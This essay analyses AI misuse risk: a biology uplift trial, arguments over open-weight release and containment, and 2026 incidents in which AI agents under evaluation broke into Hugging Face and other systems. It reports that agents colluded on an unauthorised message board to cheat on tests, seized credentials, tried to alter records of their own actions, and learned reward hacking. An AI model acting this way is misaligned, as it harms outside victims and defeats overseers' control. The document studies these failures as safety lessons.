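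Making biological weapons takes physical work as well as information. Aum Shinrikyo had educated members and plenty of money but lacked practical skill, and AI might supply that skill. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from genetic material, some with access to AI models and the others with only ordinary internet resources. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group.

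Those percentages correspond to about four people and five people, far too few to rule out an effect in either direction. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with AI having nearly tripled the chance of finishing or having cut it to about a fifth. In a secondary analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks and estimated that people with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot. Making a weapon takes many steps, so even a modest improvement at each would matter.

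The trial is weak evidence about later models, since the best models have kept improving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Tests of that sort measure the quality of the advice but not whether people can carry it out, which the trial was meant to measure. The trial also studied novices, so it doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

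The trial is more informative about the open models of early 2026. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published that January, scores 148 on the Capabilities Index, and OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of mid-2025, scores 147. General scores are only a rough guide to skill in biology, but anyone can probably now get help about as good as the help tested in the trial. The results are mildly reassuring about that level of help. If the lag stays under a year, the models of late 2026 will have open equivalents in 2027, and the trial doesn't show whether those will be as harmless.

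### Limiting spread or preparing for it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should limit the spread of dangerous AI anyway. Under their plan, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, states would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, companies would guard the parameters of powerful models, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. The aim was to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from getting the means of mass destruction, which is less ambitious than keeping AI from every rival state.

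Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued against containment in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). As the computing power needed for a given ability falls, she wrote, a government trying to contain it has to control increasingly ordinary computers. She proposed treating the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which societies prepare. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that concentrating AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, because the failure of one holder could do great damage. They preferred defences at the point of attack, such as email filters that catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

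The measured lags support Toner on feasibility, since nobody has kept a general AI capability out of open models for much more than a year. But her buffer exists only because some developers keep their best models closed and chips are scarce, so adaptation depends partly on the controls that non-proliferation would strengthen. Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course, in which developers publish a model's parameters only after there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks.

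How long a buffer needs to be depends on the threat. Four to seven months is enough for a software company to find and repair many flaws, but not for every hospital to install the repairs. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, but about different victims. Preparations for a new pathogen, including vaccines, protective equipment and better ventilation, take years, so the case for limiting access is much stronger there.

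### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, put part of this dispute into a mathematical model. A laboratory has a model useful for both attack and defence, and must decide whether to release it. If it withholds the model, other people look for a substitute. They might steal the parameters, distil the model, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, which is the same simplification Hellman made about nuclear war. If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has none after t years is

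e^(−λt)

If the model is released at the start, the group's expected gain t years later is therefore q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to the group. Groups that would soon have found a substitute anyway gain little.

In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies and organised criminals wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute when a technology is withheld. Defenders, who include many small organisations and volunteer programmers, wait 1.43 years. If the technology is equally useful to both groups, release would have added 0.39 units of capability to the attackers and 0.50 to the defenders after one year. Withholding delays defenders more than attackers whenever attackers find substitutes sooner. If attackers instead wait five years on average and defenders eight months, release adds almost four times as much capability to the attackers as to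 the defenders.

Something like the first situation arose in July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This is a single incident, and nobody compared the models under the same conditions, but it shows that safeguards can block people doing legitimate security work.

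Even so, the inequality isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Opportunistic attackers lack the means to find a substitute, so a public release gives them nearly all of the model's usefulness. A unit of capability may also let attackers do more harm than it lets defenders prevent. Commey therefore compares overall welfare under four policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with removable safeguards, and immediate release with hardly any safeguards.

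Early access helps only if the selected defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If they deploy protection at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

A long delay can be nearly useless if defenders are slow. In the main example, defenders need about five months on average, and a head start of 1.72 years gives them a 72 per cent chance of succeeding. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and extending it forever would hardly help.

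The policy of early access followed by release wins the main example, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then release | 31.3% |
| Permanent control | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

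Permanent control was best in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrow ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wide ones. It did best where opportunistic misuse was severe. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so the shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. Commey also warns that the measured lag of open models is not the same as an attacker's waiting time, so the British and Epoch AI figures can't be used directly in the formulas.

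The model also discounts the future steeply, so a loss two years away counts about half as much as a loss today. In the main example, postponing the one-off loss from irreversible release by 1.72 years raises welfare by 0.17 units through discounting alone, while early access beats immediate release by only 0.045 units. Someone who minds harm in 2028 as much as harm in 2026 would value delay only if it reduced the eventual harm, and so might rank the policies differently.

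### A barrier that lasts two years

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a new AI capability would let criminals do $10 billion of damage in its first year of general availability. As defenders adapt, the damage halves each year, to $5 billion, then $2.5 billion, and so on. The total over all years is $20 billion.

Now suppose that developers contain the capability for exactly two years, after which everybody has it. Trusted defenders get access immediately and adapt as fast as they would have under attack. When containment fails, damage starts at $2.5 billion a year and totals $5 billion. This is $15 billion less than without containment, even though containment eventually failed completely. If the public loses $4 billion a year in benefits during the delay, the net gain is $7 billion.

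| What happens during the two years | Total damage | Damage avoided | Benefits lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders prepare at full speed | $5 billion | $15 billion | $8 billion | $7 billion |
| Defenders prepare at half speed | $10 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Defenders prepare at full speed, but criminals responsible for half the damage get the capability at once | $12.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $8 billion | −$0.5 billion |
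| Defenders do nothing | $20 billion | None | $8 billion | −$8 billion |

Under the same assumptions as in the top row, a six-month delay would avoid $5.9 billion of damage and cost $2 billion in lost benefits. The net gain of $3.9 billion is more than half the net gain from a two-year delay.

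## AI incidents compared with the historical disasters

A developer that keeps its best models secret can still lose control of them. In 2026, some of the most closely held AI models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. The models were running as agents, so they could use software tools and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Commentators soon compared the break-ins with Three Mile Island and predicted an AI equivalent of Chernobyl.

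### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off the safeguards that normally make its models refuse such work, to see their full ability. Agents broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models, to look for the answers instead of solving the exercises. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

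The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were running an internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

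The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

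Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach that day, still unaware that its own agents had done it. Over the next few days, OpenAI staff investigated a break-in on their own network and found Hugging Face credentials there. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) says that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials on 20 July, learned that they had already been cancelled, and only then realised that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI told the public the next day.

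OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Around the end of May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the agents and decided the evaluation could continue. The attack on Hugging Face followed within about two weeks.

### Other incidents up to November 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that harmful code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Meta also said one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

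In September, an OpenAI agent was reported to have bypassed controls on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and opened non-public files. No patient records were found, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). The same month, Spain's data protection agency was investigating a case in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data, according to Townsend's *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (2026).

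In October, a security researcher, rather than a large AI company, was testing an AI hacking tool when it left its test environment and copied data from WorkOS, an American technology company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) dates the first confirmed access to 25 October. An employee noticed the unusual load on 30 October, after the mass download had finished. The data included customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and correspondence with the company. The researcher came forward and said that it had been an accident and that he had deleted the data. An independent firm confirmed that his tool was responsible.

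In all of these tests, the developer or researcher meant no harm to the victims. The clearest case of misuse is an earlier one, which Anthropic reported in November 2025. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 technology companies, banks, government agencies and chemical manufacturers. Fortune quotes Anthropic's description of it as the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention". Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, and said that the group got into only a small number of the targets. Some security researchers complained that the company published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

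| Incident | When it happened | First public account | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | By mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Three organisations breached |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Private code copied, credentials and internal data exposed |
| Medicare portal | By September 2026 | September 2026 | Non-public files opened |
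| WorkOS | From 25 October 2026 | By November 2026 | Customers' contact details and correspondence copied |

In a more alarming account, David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN that AI agents had broken into one of his customers' systems, stolen data and encrypted the entire file system within 14 minutes, and that the company noticed only after about four and a half hours. According to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data*, Kennedy did not name the company and nobody has independently verified his account.

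The list is incomplete. METR documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Even a complete list would not give a failure rate. A dozen serious incidents a year would be worrying, but it could still be a very low rate per run, because AI companies run agents in enormous numbers.

### Who compares AI with which disaster

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has made the comparison most often. He told Channel 4 News that the Hugging Face attack was like Three Mile Island and that a Chernobyl was still to come (Dir.bg, *"Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде*). On 3 November 2026, he told the *Guardian* that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*).

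Hinton imagined an AI attack, not a nuclear accident. In his scenario, AI acting on its own or under someone's direction causes a long blackout by attacking power generation, or brings down the financial system. He thought society could recover from such an attack, and that it would make world leaders pay attention.

This is a bold forecast. If "we'll see" means a 90 per cent chance in the 14 months to the end of 2027, it implies a risk of about 15 per cent a month. No AI attack is known to have caused such a blackout in the 14 months after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. But 14 months without one rules out only monthly risks above about 19 per cent, so it doesn't refute his forecast.

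Earlier attacks on power grids give some reason to doubt Hinton's scenario. In December 2015, skilled hackers widely believed to work for Russia cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand at the substations. AI may make such attacks easier to carry out, but Hinton's scenario also requires repairs to take far longer.

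A small accident is a warning of a large one only if the same weakness could cause both, which limits the comparison with Three Mile Island. Chernobyl came seven years after Three Mile Island, but in another country and in a different type of reactor, with a fault in its control rods that the American plant didn't have. One such pair is hardly evidence that small accidents signal that large ones are coming, as the comparison suggests.

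Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, compared the risk to the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937. He told the *Guardian* early in 2026 that the disaster had destroyed interest in airships worldwide and that "a similar moment is a real risk for AI". Futurism, which quotes him, also cites a report in *The Economist* that leaders of AI companies fear a Chernobyl-style event involving their own technology. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for a first AI disaster that would bring strict regulation, according to an Axios report summarised in UNIAN's *"На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль": хрещений батько ШІ попередив про майбутню катастрофу*. Specialists Axios consulted expected the disaster within six to 12 months, and most often predicted a cyberattack on banks, the internet, electricity or water.

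### Two meanings of a "Chernobyl moment"

Hinton is talking mainly about damage, and Wooldridge about the collapse of an industry's reputation. People use "Chernobyl" for both, but an accident can cause either one without the other.

| Event | Deaths | What happened to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| *Hindenburg*, 1937 | 36 | Passenger airships disappeared |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None detectable | American reactor orders, already falling, stopped for nearly 30 years |
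| Bhopal, 1984 | Thousands | Stricter rules, but chemical production kept growing |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 30 at first, perhaps thousands later | Italy closed its reactors, while France and Japan kept building |

An accident's death toll is a poor guide to how much trust a technology loses. The crash of the American naval airship *Akron* killed 73 people, more than the *Hindenburg* fire did four years later, but newsreel cameras filmed the *Hindenburg* burning. Passengers also lost little by giving up airships, because they were slow and aeroplanes were about to replace them on the Atlantic route, while the chemical industry had no such easy replacement.

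AI is closer to chemicals than to airships in that companies already use it for many unrelated purposes and have no close substitute. A disaster might therefore lead to strict rules in some countries and hardly any in others, as Chernobyl did. Even a large failure may not lead to strict rules anywhere. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments around the world, but the company kept most of its customers.

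The two meanings also lead to different policies. Someone who wants to prevent great harm will protect power stations and hospitals. A company that mainly fears for its reputation also has a reason to prevent disasters, but it has a reason to conceal small incidents too, and investigators need to know about those to prevent larger ones.

### The incidents and the disasters side by side

The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented of the AI incidents, so the comparison uses it.

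| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Bhopal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None detectable | 30 early, about 4,000 to 16,000 projected in all | 2,500 to 10,000 early, more later | None known |
| Reversibility | Reactor lost, clean-up took 14 years | Land near the plant still closed | Permanent injuries | Credentials replaceable, copied data less so |
| Sites | One | One, with fallout across Europe | One | Two companies' systems and four other accounts |
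| Speed | Over two hours | About 45 seconds from the start of the test | About two hours from first signs to the main release | Several days |
| Warning signs | Similar fault at another plant in 1977 | Control rod fault found in 1983 | Inspection in 1982 | Agents seen misbehaving about six weeks earlier, alarm on 27 June |
| Responsible operator | A power company | The Soviet state | Union Carbide's Indian firm | OpenAI, unknown to the victim at first |
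| Outside inspection | Presidential commission | IAEA, with a major revision after six years | Rival inquiries, no full trial | Three people, six days at OpenAI |
| Ability to shut down | Chain reaction stopped, heat continued | Shutdown raised the power | No way to stop the reaction | Hugging Face shut the agents out, OpenAI withdrew the model |

The incident ranks with Three Mile Island or below it in harm. None of the AI incidents in this section is known to have killed anyone, whereas Bhopal killed thousands in a few days. But AI systems have killed people in other settings. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman in Arizona. Futurism reports that the US military refused to say whether AI was used to help plan a 2026 strike that destroyed an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 160 people. AI's full death toll may stay unknown because armies keep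 their targeting methods secret.

Harm was low at Three Mile Island and at Hugging Face for different reasons. At Three Mile Island, a thick concrete building stood between the damaged core and the public. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents had already passed the barriers meant to hold them, and the damage stayed small partly because they were looking for the answers to a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. That is reassuring about these agents' aims, but it gives no protection against an agent with the same access whose task requires deleting files.

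### Pressure, barriers and disclosure

The AI incidents most resemble the historical disasters in how people handled warnings. Before the accidents, engineers knew about the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods, inspectors had listed the faults at Bhopal, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents using the message board, but work continued in each case. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

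Missing barriers are another parallel, although the reasons differ. The managers at Bhopal let safety equipment fall out of use in a plant that was losing money. OpenAI switched off its safeguards on purpose, because it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do so. That reason is legitimate, but it left the isolation of the test environment as nearly the only barrier. When engineers have to disable one barrier for a test, they need a stronger one elsewhere. Chernobyl also exploded during a test, under conditions that nobody had analysed.

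The evidence for production pressure is weaker. AI companies compete to release better models, and OpenAI said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". But nothing published shows that the staff on call let the evaluation continue on 27 June because of a deadline. They may have misjudged what they saw.

Whether disclosure was late depends on which event the delay is measured from. OpenAI told the public within about a day of learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, while the Soviet government took more than two and a half days to announce the explosion at Chernobyl. However, OpenAI did not publish the warnings of May and June until its technical report of 26 August. The comparison with Chernobyl's late disclosure fits Anthropic's evaluations better, because the earliest of those breaches happened about three months before the company disclosed them.

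Outsiders have also seen less of the evidence than they did after Three Mile Island. President Carter's commission could compel witnesses to testify and published its report within seven months. METR and Redwood sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment and could read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. According to Greenblatt, this excluded important topics: the earlier message boards, the continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, whether the safeguards worked, and whether the planned remedies would work. Public authorities may obtain more evidence, since Alabama's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI.

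### Differences between agents and reactors

AI incidents can be harder to trace than reactor accidents, because a reactor has a fixed location and a known owner. Hugging Face reported a crime by an unknown attacker and learned five days later that the attacker was a well-known company that meant no harm. WorkOS learned who was responsible because the researcher came forward. If the researcher had kept quiet, the company would probably have counted the incident as an ordinary theft. As more people run hacking agents, victims will find it harder to tell accidents from crimes, and accident statistics will become less reliable.

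OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it, a far more complete shutdown than the Soviet authorities could achieve with a burning reactor. But this works only while the developer controls every copy. If the same ability appears in a published model within a year, as recent lags suggest, no single company can withdraw it. A fault shared by all copies could also cause trouble in many places at once, whereas the explosion at Chernobyl did not damage the other reactors of its type.

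Agents can also learn to defeat the barriers around them. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training after they used unintended methods, including one that copied the answer it was supposed to work out. Such rewards make the behaviour more likely, whereas the water and graphite in a reactor behave the same way however often it runs. Some of the agents in July tried to alter the records of what they had done, although Greenblatt reports that the investigators saw no successful changes to the original transcripts. The instruments at Three Mile Island misled the operators because of their design, which an engineer could fix with a better gauge. But engineers monitoring agents have to consider that the agents may act differently because they are being monitored.

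Defenders of computer systems have more time to respond than the operators at Chernobyl did, at least for now. The operators had seconds between the first alarm and the explosion, too little time to deliberate. OpenAI had weeks between the first signs and the attack. If Kennedy's account of a 14-minute attack is true, defenders are already losing that advantage in some cases.

### Six lessons from older disasters

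Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that AI companies are repeating well-known organisational mistakes. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book that blamed car makers for deaths the industry had blamed on drivers. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's performance. The paper's main point is that a model's good score doesn't make the whole system safe, because the system also includes managers, deadlines and users.

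| Lesson not learned | Earlier disasters | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations misjudge risk | *Challenger*, Three Mile Island | Companies treat test scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives reward growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Haste becomes permanent | Chernobyl, the submarine *Scorpion* | Talk of a race, very short product cycles |
| Staff hide bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Managers sideline research on harms |
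| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Companies rely on filters and guard models |
| Blame falls on the operator | Uber's self-driving car, Air France 447, Chernobyl | The person checking the output takes responsibility |

Kroll and colleagues say that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand and that social and economic pressures kept them from acting.

Their account of Chernobyl contains some mistakes. They attribute the delay of the test to factories' end-of-quarter quotas, but the accident happened in late April, in the first month of a quarter. They also write that investigators found no departure from procedure by the operators, but the IAEA's advisers found that the operators had changed the test plan on the spot and left too few control rods in the core. The general argument still holds, since the electricity grid's controllers did ask for the delay and the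 designers did leave a known fault in place.

A bigger problem is that Kroll and colleagues draw their six lessons from organisations that had disasters. Haste and reluctance to hear bad news are common in all kinds of organisations, and most hurried organisations never have a disaster. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that these conditions are widespread in the information technology industry. The lessons are therefore useful for deciding what to fix but poor predictors of which company will have an accident.

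Their most practical advice is for an organisation to agree in advance to treat a raised concern as decisive. Without that agreement, they argue, permission to raise concerns achieves little. Their example is the "error budget" used by engineers who keep large websites running, which limits how much a service may fail in a given period. When a service exceeds the limit, the team stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult.

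OpenAI could have had a similar rule to stop an evaluation whenever an agent accessed the internet without authorisation. Its staff would then have stopped in May or June, without having to judge during a shift how serious the signs were. The rule would also have stopped some harmless tests, which seems acceptable given what happened in July.

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not too new for ordinary safety science to apply, and they object to discussing risks "from AI" as if the technology acted alone. The Hugging Face incident supports the first point, because a better rule about alarms would probably have prevented it. It supports the second less well, because hundreds of agents cooperated on a plan that no person had given them, and an explanation based only on managers and incentives omits this.

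### The nuclear industry as a model

In an opinion article of 24 October 2026, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj calls the largest AI companies "hostages of one another". If one deploys a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may feel free or obliged to do the same, and a single disaster could ruin all their reputations. He considers government regulation essential but asks whether the companies can act sooner on their own, and says the nuclear industry managed to regulate itself.

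After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. It sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant and grades it against the others. The companies had a selfish reason to cooperate, because the public would not distinguish a careless plant from a careful one. An engineer who finds a fault at one plant now has a way to warn the others, which did not exist when a valve stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977.

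But the institute always worked alongside a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years, with too little effect. Managers took its private criticism more seriously once they knew that a regulator could close the plant.

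AI companies are also in a harder position than the electricity companies of 1979. Most electricity companies sold power in their own territories and didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, and a detailed account of how a model misbehaved may reveal how the company trained it. The nuclear institute could also inspect every American power reactor, because each was licensed and at a known site. A group of AI companies could cover the most capable models, where most of the known incidents began, but it would have had no authority over the researcher whose tool broke into WorkOS.

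Hinton told the *Guardian* that companies should have to give an independent body good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before they release it, as drug makers do for the US Food and Drug Administration. Tom's Guide's *We would have been better off never developing it* quotes his comparison with thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. A regulator would also need rules for tests inside the company, much as governments license both vaccines and the laboratories that study dangerous pathogens.

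### Whether incidents in testing show that oversight works

An optimist can read the events of 2026 differently. Companies test models to discover dangerous behaviour before the public uses them, and in this case their tests did so. OpenAI withdrew the research model and paused other work. The agents' reasoning was readable enough for outside investigators to reconstruct much of what had happened. The dangerous behaviour was discovered without any deaths, whereas the flaw in the Chernobyl control rods contributed to a fatal accident.

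This argument is right that the information is valuable, and high-reliability organisations treat near misses the same way. But a test is evidence of working oversight only if the people running it notice the problem and stop it before outsiders suffer. At Hugging Face, the victim stopped the attack and published it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. At WorkOS, one of the victim's employees noticed the attack five days late. Anthropic's three breaches became public months after the first one. The 2025 espionage campaign is a better example of successful oversight because the developer detected it, although only after it had begun.

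In the alarm of 27 June, the monitoring tool worked and the staff found the right cause, but they then wrongly decided to carry on. A clear rule about when to stop would have helped, whereas better detection would have made little difference.

Nobody can tell from the published cases how many incidents developers catch in time. Companies have little reason to announce incidents they stopped at once, so these may be missing from the record. Forbidden actions by agents that nobody noticed are also missing. METR has asked companies to log such events systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Companies could also stage unauthorised actions without telling the staff on call, and count how often the staff notice and stop them.
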